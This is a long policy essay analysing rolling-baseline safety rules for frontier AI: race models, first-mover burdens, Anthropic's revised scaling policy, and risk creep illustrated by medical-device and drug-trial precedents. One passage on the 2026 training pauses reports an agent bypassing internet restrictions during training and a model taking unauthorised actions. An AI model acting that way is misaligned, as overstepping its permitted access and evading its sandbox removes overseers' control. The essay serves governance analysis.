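If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, then each chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

Safety = range of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

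With a capability range of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, they choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. A wider range of capability also lowers the chance of disaster, because a team then gains relatively little from reducing safety.

Information can increase the chance of disaster. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 know their own capabilities, or know each other's as well, that chance rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to take more risk. Rules that require developers to learn a great deal about their competitors may have the same drawback. However, the information in this model concerns capability before anyone has finished, whereas a developer applying an access-counting baseline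 mostly needs to know about the safeguards on an AI model already released.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's safety matters. Their model has no second release, so it cannot include a rolling baseline or a developer that receives relief for releasing after a rival. It supports the general point that a prize for being first can lead teams to accept more danger, but it does not show whether changing the baseline would make that prize larger.

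### When companies rush and when they hang back

A more recent model, from *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), allows both rushing and waiting. Each of two companies can release its product in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. Releasing reveals whether the product is safe. If it is unsafe, the company pays for part of the resulting harm and withdraws the product before the second period.

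A safe product earns 1 per period for a company that has the whole market. If both companies release at the same time, they split the market equally. If one releases first, it keeps more than half of the market after the other enters. The products may be similar, so if one is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too.

In an example with perfect private tests, each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and a disaster costs the company 5. Releasing without testing brings an expected gain of 0.8 and an expected cost of 1, for a net loss of 0.2. The companies' combined payoff would be highest if both waited for their tests.

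But suppose a company that goes first keeps 80% of the market instead of half. The extra 30% is valuable when both products are safe. If the risks are independent, the probability that both are safe is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the expected gain from going first is 0.192, slightly less than the loss of 0.2. If the rival also releases early, however, each company has half the market and bears half the loss, or 0.1, which the gain more than covers. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both companies wait and one in which both rush because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the second a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

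Similar technology can make the race harder to avoid. When the two products' risks are correlated, a company whose product is safe is more likely to face a rival whose product is also safe, which makes an early hold on customers more valuable. If the correlation is 0.5, the chance that both products are safe rises to 72%, and the gain from going first rises to 0.216. This exceeds the full loss of 0.2, so each company releases early whatever it expects the other to do.

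Companies can also wait longer than is best for them jointly, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry. In another case, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 25.5%, and private tests detect a danger only 75% of the time. The other figures are the same. A company that goes first alone can expect to earn 0.07, while its rival learns from the result and can expect 0.15. If both wait and test, each can expect 0.09. Neither therefore wants to go first, although together they would earn 0.22 if one did and only 0.19 if both waited.

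The authors find that as a technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, competition first produces a race to the bottom, then insufficient entry, and finally no distortion, because the risk is then high enough to keep both companies out. "Insufficient" is judged by the companies' profits, so if a disaster would greatly harm everyone else, society may still be better off when neither releases early.

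This model has no rolling baseline either. A rival's release affects a company's market share and information, but not the safeguards anyone requires of it. The information can even have the opposite effect from a rolling baseline. With a 20% initial chance of danger, a correlation of 0.5 and tests that detect 75% of dangers, a company whose product passes its test would estimate a 6% chance that the product is unsafe. That estimate falls to 3% if the rival's product has proved safe and rises to 27% if it has caused a disaster.

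Under a rolling baseline, a rival's dangerous release makes a company's own model look less risky, because the model now adds less to the world's total risk. But the release is also evidence that similar models may be dangerous, which is a reason for the company to worry more about its own. A company that counts only the first effect could relax its safeguards despite new evidence that it needs them more.

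The model's main limitation here is its assumption that every unsafe product can be withdrawn without further harm, which isn't true of published weights. Under the model's assumptions, Choi and colleagues find that making companies liable for the right share of a disaster would align their joint interest with society's, but each could still gain by releasing before the other. They suggest that governments reduce first-mover advantages and the similarity between technologies, or regulate directly where they can't.

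### What medical products show about a burden on pioneers

If a burden on going first discourages companies, financially constrained companies should be less likely to be pioneers. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, the study that found a 7.2-month delay for pioneering medical devices, offers some evidence of this. According to an earlier summary, the study used data from 1977 to 2007 and compared the first device in each category with the next company's. Financially constrained companies' share of the pioneers was 25 to 52% lower than their share of the followers.

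According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, the delay consumed 16 to 21% of the market exclusivity a pioneer could expect before competitors arrived. The delay may not explain the whole difference, since small companies may have other reasons to avoid new categories, such as the cost of research. Still, the pattern fits the game in which a heavy burden on the first mover makes going second more attractive.

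Richer companies went ahead despite the delay. Frontier AI developers are probably more like these companies than like small device makers, since training the most capable models already requires a lot of money. A modest first-mover burden might therefore deter few of the developers that could be first.

The burden on device makers also shrank once the regulator issued formal guidance on what an application should contain and how officials would evaluate it. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40% on average. Unlike skipping safeguards because a rival did, clearer procedures can shorten a follower's review without making its product less safe.

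American drug approvals show the opposite pattern. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, 2010) describes a system that treats the first companies in an exclusive market niche more favourably than later ones. In the paper's model, this can happen even when the later drugs are better. The paper attributes the pattern to regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over their regulator, and to the co-optation of consumers.

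A rule of that kind would reward speed. In the game, if the first developer had to spend only 1 on safeguards and the second still had to spend 3, they would earn 9 and 3 respectively, and the first developer's lead would grow from 4 to 6. Something similar could happen in AI if early developers shaped the standards for later ones. Williams and colleagues note that companies with proactive safety measures may gain more influence over how governments design and apply regulation. However, that advantage would come from preparing early for regulation, not from a rolling baseline.

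### Competition or a baseline

AI companies seem to hurry when their rivals make progress. Qi recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks. OpenAI moved resources from other planned products to speed up its next release. Industry sources described models going out with little holding time and managers overruling employees who had asked for delays.

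Competition alone can explain this. Google's model had beaten ChatGPT at ordinary tasks, which threatened OpenAI's position whether or not Google had good safeguards. Nothing in the account indicates that OpenAI reduced its required safeguards because Google had already released a dangerous capability. OpenAI would have had to announce such a change under the competitor clause it had adopted that April.

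The two explanations predict different behavior. A company acting on an access-counting baseline should relax safeguards only for dangers where the rival's model is comparable, and only if the rival's protections are weak. A company worried about customers should speed up after any impressive rival release, however well guarded. Telling the explanations apart requires seeing what a company changed in its risk assessment as well as when it released its next model.

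Release dates alone are also weak evidence because companies with similar computing resources might finish at about the same time without reacting to one another. Qi cites a cluster of four frontier models released in November 2025 by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as striking confirmation of the preemption model. The paper says they came out within six days, but the dates it lists run from 12 to 24 November. And if the more plausible reading of Qi's own example is right, preemption should produce an early leader and a late follower rather than a cluster.

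Qi treats Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 as confirmation too. Here the stated reason does resemble a comparison with rivals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other companies continued. He was claiming that one developer's restraint would do little to change the world's risk. That is closer to marginal reasoning than a complaint about lost customers would be, although a company under commercial pressure would also have reason to say it.

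## What happens to a cautious developer that arrives late

Kaplan's remark was about how one developer's restraint affects the world. The second criticism of a rolling baseline is that a company is itself left worse off than rivals that took less care if it holds back to build safeguards.

A company can also be late because it is less able. Suppose Alder releases an unguarded model in January. Birch has an equally capable model ready then but holds it until July to build safeguards. Cedar, which has less computing power, doesn't finish an equivalent model until July and has built no safeguards. By then the yearly risk is 3%, and an unguarded release by either company would add 0.2 percentage points. Both pass the rule that a release may add at most 0.5 points, because a rolling baseline depends on when a model is released, whatever the reason for the delay.

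Cedar benefits immediately because it can release a model it would otherwise have had to hold back. Birch gets permission to do without safeguards it has already built.

### Safeguards that lose their credit

Birch's safeguards would have made a large difference to the yearly risk in January, but the same safeguards make only a small difference by July. The figures below come from the earlier examples.

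| Already on the market | Yearly risk if Birch releases with safeguards | Yearly risk if Birch releases without them | Reduction from the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such model | 1.3% | 3.0% | 1.7 points |
| Alder's model, guarded | 1.4% | 3.0% | 1.6 points |
| Alder's model, unguarded | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.2 points |

If misusers can easily switch to Alder's unguarded model, 0.2 points is the right figure for misuse. Birch's safeguards may also protect its own users from accidents, and Alder's release doesn't reduce that benefit. A marginal assessment that covers only misuse omits this benefit.

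Under a capability-counting baseline, Birch's safeguards get credit for preventing only 0.2 points, though they actually prevent 1.6, even when Alder has been careful.

Birch may anticipate this. Suppose it thinks in January that there is an even chance that Alder will release without safeguards, and that otherwise nobody will release. The expected reduction from Birch's own safeguards is then 0.95 points (0.5 × 1.7 + 0.5 × 0.2). Birch could also satisfy its rule without building anything, by waiting for Alder to release. Waiting idly would earn Birch the same pass in July as six months of safety work, with less work.

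By July, Birch has lost six months of revenue and paid its engineers. Removing the safeguards won't bring that money back, but it can still save the cost of running them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes the work of running safeguards at Anthropic, where he advises on safety policy. Anthropic wanted its models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Staff had to build classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, into its products and keep them cheap to run. They also had to update the classifiers as the products changed, deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same checks. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

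Cedar bears none of this burden. In the earlier payoff game, a follower earned 3 with safeguards and 6 without them, so if Birch kept its safeguards, it would earn half as much as Cedar.

The rolling baseline causes only part of Birch's loss. Alder had the market to itself for six months because it released a model that failed the test, and Birch would have lost that time under a fixed baseline too. But under a fixed baseline, Cedar would also have needed safeguards. If those safeguards took Cedar six months to build, Birch would have been on the market for half a year before Cedar arrived, a reward for starting early that the rolling baseline removes.

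### What caution can earn

Caution can also benefit a developer. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company known for safety may earn a "trust premium" that helps it attract customers, partners and skilled staff. It may be ready for regulation before its rivals, and a strong safety record may protect its reputation after an incident.

They don't estimate how large these benefits are, and some may arrive too late to help Birch. Being ready for regulation helps only once governments regulate. A good record helps after an incident only if the public distinguishes between companies, and it may not if the incident turns people against AI in general. Customers also have to be able to tell that Birch's safeguards are better than Cedar's, and much of the difference is invisible to someone who never asks a dangerous question.

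The evidence on staff is a little more concrete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many people joined the company because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it after hearing this a few times. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which hiring and similar pressures lead rivals to copy good practice.

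In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the practice but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think will get them the job, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits. Amodei is also an interested party. His account suggests that caution helps with recruitment, but it doesn't show whether it helps enough for Birch to recover six months of revenue.

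Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports some of Amodei's examples, including delaying the Mythos model and filtering biology questions very aggressively. Mowshowitz agrees that such choices were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

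### Dropping the unconditional promise

A developer that promises to wait for adequate safeguards whatever its rivals do could easily end up in Birch's position. Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 of the policy dropped that language. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

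If risk is judged at the margin, Birch's caution does little good once Alder has released. Anthropic's argument about collective action implies that this caution could even do harm, because Birch would fall behind.

Whether risk rises when a careful company falls behind depends on what the company achieves by staying at the frontier. If its research and example make other companies' models safer, everyone loses something when it falls behind. If its main effect is to make rivals hurry, its absence could reduce the risk. Amodei writes that a leading company can influence others towards better practice more strongly, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that a company can still have some of this influence when it isn't leading.

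Mowshowitz thinks that concession weakens the case for staying in front. In his view, Anthropic draws its rivals into racing towards superintelligence as well as competing on safety, and the safety standards that competition produces are still badly inadequate.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it on different grounds. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and says he wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a central aim. METR's original proposal already suggested an escape clause for a developer whose rivals rushed ahead. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, and then admit that its own work was no longer safe.

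His main argument concerns what he calls a grey zone, where a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. In his example, Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, when it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work because of such inconclusive evidence would fall behind its rivals, and he expects most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

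Karnofsky also argues that the next level of safeguards was out of reach. People generally took the old policy to require protecting the weights against state-backed thieves once models reached certain capabilities, and Anthropic's leaders thought models were reasonably likely to reach them within two years. He sees no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Staff had worked urgently towards the earlier, achievable standard. With this one, they could either try measures that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't apply soon.

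His account of the earlier standard also supports keeping some firm promises. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the old policy. That suggests a binding commitment can work when the developer can meet it in time, and that the problem was promising something much harder.

Williams and Freund (2026), two GovAI analysts, came to a mixed view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They first reacted negatively, partly because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted governments to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report that also justifies a release won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will cite the change to justify weakening their own commitments without matching Anthropic's new disclosures.

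Their view became more positive on closer study, especially because they think the Risk Reports and the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, make Anthropic more transparent. The dropped promise worried them less than it might have, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used its competitor clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They think it is better to be open about the constraint. But they also think Anthropic should press harder for regulation if it believes the problem is one of collective action. They think it could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

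Readers who replied to Karnofsky's post were angrier. Some said that Anthropic employees had told them the policy bound the company, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. Others objected that he treats political will as outside the company's control, when Anthropic could help create it by saying publicly that a pause was desirable.

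Amodei has since promised more broadly that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely, though he believes it can. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei doesn't explain why the company would notice in time, or why it would then stop.

### Duties that depend on having a lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces part of the old promise with conditional duties, listed in Appendix A. Two of them require Anthropic to delay development and release if necessary, but only for "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause. If progress normally brings a ninefold gain each year, doubling its speed would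 bring an 81-fold gain, since two years of progress would fit into one.

Help with biological weapons therefore doesn't trigger either duty. For a highly capable model, they work as follows.

| Anthropic's situation | What Appendix A requires |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until the case is made or the lead is no longer significant |
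| Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor is close and cannot make a strong safety case | No duty to delay |

The weaker duty to try to adopt a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar also applies. Anthropic adds that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

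The first row is a first-mover burden that Anthropic has placed on itself. The second row places a burden on a late arrival, because Anthropic would have to match careful rivals even if they had released first. In the third row, a single careless competitor is enough to remove the duty to delay, however careful the others are.

Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to begin with strong requirements and could lower them if rivals fell short, whereas under version 3 it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For a highly capable model, the two policies would often lead to similar requirements if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. When it doesn't know, the old policy left the strong requirements in place, while the new one leaves the weak ones. Anthropic says that in many cases it won't have enough information to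 tell which situation it is in relative to its rivals.

A rival gains less from a leader's delay if the leader's duty to wait ends when its lead shrinks. If the leader has promised to wait indefinitely, the rival can overtake it. Under Appendix A, the leader starts moving again once the rival gets close.

The rule seems to make a developer delay when it has the least to lose by delaying. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and considers a lead of less than one month insignificant. It can spend two months on safeguards and still release first. If the safeguards take six weeks, Anthropic completes them and loses some early revenue. If they take a year, Anthropic stops after two months with most of the work undone, just as a second company is about to produce a similar system. In that case, the length of the delay depends on how close the nearest rival is, regardless of how dangerous the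 model is.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Leads of that size could give a developer time for better monitoring or another round of testing, but not for the protection against state-backed thieves that Karnofsky thinks might take years.

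The rule also gives Anthropic, which judges its own lead, a commercial reason to underestimate that lead. Rivals' secrecy makes underestimating easier, because the first duty applies only when there is clear evidence that nobody else is close. A rival that exaggerates its progress could also shorten the delay.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training between July and November 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face breach. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then became the second of the leading companies to reveal such a pause. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

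In September, after an agent got past internet restrictions during a training run, OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and any use that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses followed failures at the companies themselves, so they are weak evidence about whether either company would stop for a danger it had only predicted. A company that has just lost control of an agent also has legal and commercial reasons to stop. Because both companies lost weeks in the same summer, neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone.

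Anthropic's delay in November is a better test. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted this, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safeguards by January. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports the training delay.

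Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic did delay on its own, nine months after it had stopped promising to, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be cautious without a binding commitment. But six weeks fits within a lead of a few months and is far shorter than the years he feared. The delay's commercial effect isn't visible yet, because a delay to training doesn't reduce sales until the finished model would have gone on the market. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is little evidence either way, but Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day Amodei announced the delay, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before.

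It isn't clear whether Appendix A required any of this. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, cites the *Financial Times* for the claim that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by 19 November. If that part is the threshold for automated research, the duties to delay could already apply. The same month, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. Version 3.4 requires progress to be about twice as fast as it was before, so this isn't enough to cross the threshold. A speedup from AI doesn't count if overall progress is steady or slowing.

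Anthropic will do less alone than it wants every company to do, and its new waiting period gives a rough measure of the difference. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days and says it may increase the number over time.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, and Techkoll reported in a headline on November 19 that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had published the weights of its Hy4 Flash model. These releases don't show whether rivals took advantage of Anthropic's delay, because both came before Amodei announced it on November 30. To respond, a rival would have to change its own training schedule, and outsiders might not see the result for months.

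In the autumn, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI later made the same commitment. This looks like an example of Amodei's race to the top, with one company's promise leading a rival to match it.

Carrying out the promise has been harder. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and The Straits Times reports that it agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR. Mowshowitz credits the companies with letting evaluators in but says they haven't provided the full access they promised, because protecting their intellectual property makes it expensive and inconvenient. This is one commentator's judgement, and it doesn't establish which company has fallen further short. But the reason he gives is a competitive one, since a company that gives evaluators full access puts its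 trade secrets at greater risk than a rival that made the same promise and gives them less.

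## How releases that each add little add up

Under a rolling baseline, a developer can avoid building safeguards by waiting for a careless rival to release first, or by advancing in steps that are each small enough to pass.

In the earlier example, Alder's model failed because it raised the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%, while the rule allowed an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points. Suppose Alder first releases three weaker versions without safeguards, each of which adds 0.5 points.

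| Alder's release | Yearly risk before and after | Points added, rolling baseline | Points added, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% → 1.5% | 0.5 (passes) | 0.5 (passes) |
| Second | 1.5% → 2% | 0.5 (passes) | 1.0 (fails) |
| Third | 2% → 2.5% | 0.5 (passes) | 1.5 (fails) |
| Fourth | 2.5% → 3% | 0.5 (passes) | 2.0 (fails) |

The fourth model failed when Alder tried to release it in a single jump. This time it passes, and Alder never has to remove the 1.5 points of risk that made up its first-mover burden.

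Several developers can raise the risk faster than one. If Alder releases alone, starting in January and needing three months between releases, the yearly risk reaches 3% in October. If Birch and Cedar also release in February and March, each going one step beyond the latest model, the risk reaches 3% in April with Alder's second release. By December the three developers have made 12 releases, all of which passed, and the yearly risk is 7%. Each developer only has to beat the newest model by a little, and competition already gives it a reason to do so, so this can happen without any coordination.

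The rule limits how much risk each release may add, but not how much developers may add in a year or how high the total may go. A yearly limit would slow the climb, but only a cap on the total would stop it. If the whole industry could add 0.5 points a year, the risk would reach 3% in four years. If Alder, Birch and Cedar could each add 0.5 points a year, it would take 16 months.

The percentage limit described earlier lets each release raise the existing risk by a tenth, so 12 releases can take it from 1% to 3.1%, and 24 can take it to almost 10%.

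A developer may also be able to choose what counts as a step. If a model would add 0.8 points, the developer could offer it to half its customers in spring and the rest in summer, and report two increases of about 0.4 points each.

A fixed baseline stops Alder after the first version, but risk can still accumulate across developers. Suppose one developer's model helps with cyberattacks, another's with chemical weapons and a third's with spreading disease, and each would add 0.5 percentage points to the original risk if released alone. All three pass, and the risk rises to 2.5%. To catch this, someone has to compare the total risk in the current world with the risk in the original one.

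### Steps too small to measure

Small steps are also hard to detect. In the toxin case, 30 of every 1,000 people succeeded with the new model, 20 with the tools of 2021 and 29 with a rival's model. A trial comparing the new model with the 2021 tools would need about 3,800 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial comparing it with the rival's model would need about 450,000 in each group for the same chance. A developer that ran the smaller trial against its rival's model would probably find no significant increase, and so might the developers that followed.

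It is easier to show in theory that developers have an incentive to take small steps than to observe that incentive in practice. OpenAI's competitor clause rules out a "meaningful" increase in risk but gives no figure, so a developer has no exact limit to stay under. Companies also release small updates for ordinary commercial reasons.

Releasing models in small steps can also improve safety, because developers and defenders can learn from the misuse of one model before a stronger one arrives. But someone has to act on what they learn. If a rule considers only the risk that the next release adds, the accumulated risk from earlier releases gives a developer no reason to stop.

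The Frontier Model Forum warns of this accumulation, or risk creep. The warning is somewhat more credible because the Forum represents companies whose releases would cause the creep, but the Forum doesn't estimate how much has happened so far.

Williams and colleagues describe a similar process in which companies weaken their safeguards. Each company reasonably judges that its own change adds little risk, and the total risk rises without anyone noticing. The researchers consider this plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total. They also expect a slow decline in safeguards to provoke a less immediate public backlash than a sudden one, so companies would be under less pressure to stop.

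The two processes can happen together, with each new model slightly more capable and slightly less protected than the last. Neither group offers evidence that this has happened in AI. Medicine has a longer record, because regulators there have judged new products against existing ones for decades.

### Medical devices and their predecessors

Most new medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, Shapiro (2014) writes that 98% of the devices that need review before sale take this route, and defends it as the right approach for most of them.

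Substantial equivalence means the FDA considers the new device at least as safe and effective as its predicate, even if no one has shown either device to be safe. The predicate may have entered the market by citing an older device, and the chain can go back to devices already on sale when Congress created the system in 1976.

Congress intended high-risk devices to go through premarket approval, a stricter process that requires clinical data. It let them use the 510(k) route temporarily, but in December 2012 the FDA still allowed 19 types of high-risk device to use it. One was the metal-on-metal hip implant, in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket.

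*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the predecessors of DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip that the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. There were 95 of them, going back more than five decades. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the ASR XL's claim of equivalence ultimately rested on three hips used before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because their patients needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

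The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled something on an earlier device, but no manufacturer had put all three together. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a split predicate. An AI developer could make the same mistake by matching its model to one rival's on biology, another's on planning experiments and a third's on working unsupervised, then concluding that a model with all three abilities adds nothing new.

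By 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales was reporting that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010.

According to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), a manufacturer could cite a device to support clearance of a new one even after the older device's maker had voluntarily recalled it, unless the FDA had ordered it off the market or a court had found it misbranded. In AI, this would be like a developer justifying a release by comparing it to a rival's model that the rival had withdrawn as too dangerous.

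The hip is an imperfect example of creep, because the original three devices were already poor and nobody has shown that each of the 95 was slightly worse than the one before. But it shows that a product can descend from dozens of others without anyone having to check how patients fared. Similarly, *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants and found no public clinical data for any of them.

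Vague terms make it easier for changes to accumulate. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, explains that the FDA lacked a clear official definition of a device's "intended use". Reviewers applied the term inconsistently and over time cleared greatly altered or even novel devices as equivalent to old ones. Words such as "comparable" and "meaningfully" leave similar room for interpretation in AI developers' rules.

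### Recalled devices and their descendants

Recall records suggest that devices with flawed predecessors are more likely to have problems themselves. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that had come through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA uses that class when a device is highly likely to injure or kill. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those (44%) had cited a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Compared with matched controls, devices that cited such a predicate had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

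That is a large difference, but the study is observational, and some kinds of device may be harder to make safely. It also measures only one part of risk creep, the danger of copying a flawed product. A chain of devices could become less safe without any one of them being bad enough to recall. Class I recalls also miss some serious failures. The FDA put the ASR XL recall in Class II, a less serious category (*Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, 2011).

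Another study, reported by the trade publication MedTech Dive, gives some support for older baselines. It found that devices were less likely to be recalled if their makers had cited older predicates. This may be because years of use had exposed the older products' flaws, but devices that resemble older products may also be simpler. The study also found that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled.

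But the 510(k) route has not filled the market with dangerous devices. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* put the chance of a recall within nine years at 12.6% for 510(k) devices and 32.0% for those with premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%. These results suggest that judging new products against old ones can work tolerably well when most of the products are not very dangerous. They don't show that comparison with a predicate is the better test, because the FDA reserves premarket approval for riskier products.

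### Drugs that are almost as good as the last one

Drug trials offer a more direct way to see whether small losses add up. When an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, doctors generally consider it unethical to give patients a placebo. Companies therefore compare a new drug with an existing one in a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse by more than an agreed margin. A small loss of benefit may be acceptable if the new drug is easier to take or has fewer side effects.

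But the next company can then compare its own drug with the slightly weaker one. If each drug keeps 80% of the benefit of the one before, the fifth successor has only about a third of the original benefit. Statisticians call this bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, explains that small losses may go undetected because these trials don't compare the older drug with a placebo. It recommends basing the margin partly on the original placebo trials, which would work like a fixed baseline.

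*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated how often this process would lead to approval of a useless drug. Each series began with a placebo trial of an effective drug, followed by ten trials of new drugs whose true benefits varied at random. A new drug passed if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than half the older drug's benefit. If it also appeared better than the older drug, it became the comparison for the next trial.

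They ran 1,000 series for each combination of conditions. The table shows the highest share of series, under each set of conditions, in which at least one ineffective drug won approval.

| Conditions | Highest share of series with an ineffective drug approved |
|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays the same from trial to trial | 6.0% |
| Drugs' effects vary at random between trials | 13.3% |
| Drugs' effects decline steadily | 16.3% |
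| Effects decline, and analysts ignore uncertainty about the older drug | 48% |

When drugs' effects stayed the same, creep was rare. In 17 of the 27 combinations Everson-Stewart and Emerson tried, no ineffective drug won approval. The 6% figure came from small trials in which most new drugs were much weaker than the first, and larger trials reduced it to 1%. The standard treatment also got better in some trials and worse in others, so the losses didn't build up steadily.

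Creep was more common when drugs became less effective over time. In the simulation, the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. This might happen if people stopped volunteering once they found a treatment that worked. A new drug could then match the older one while helping patients less than the original trial suggested. Larger trials helped less here, and even the largest had a worst case of 10.2%.

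The worst results came when analysts treated their estimate of the older drug's benefit as exact. Up to 48% of series then led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and up to 36% to the approval of a harmful one.

The range from which developers drew new drugs also mattered. In one setting with declining effects, no ineffective drug passed when that range stayed the same throughout. When candidates were on average slightly worse than the latest standard, an ineffective drug passed in 23% of series, even with the correct statistics. Drawing candidates this second way reduced creep when they varied widely, because some were much better than the standard.

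### Which conditions apply to AI

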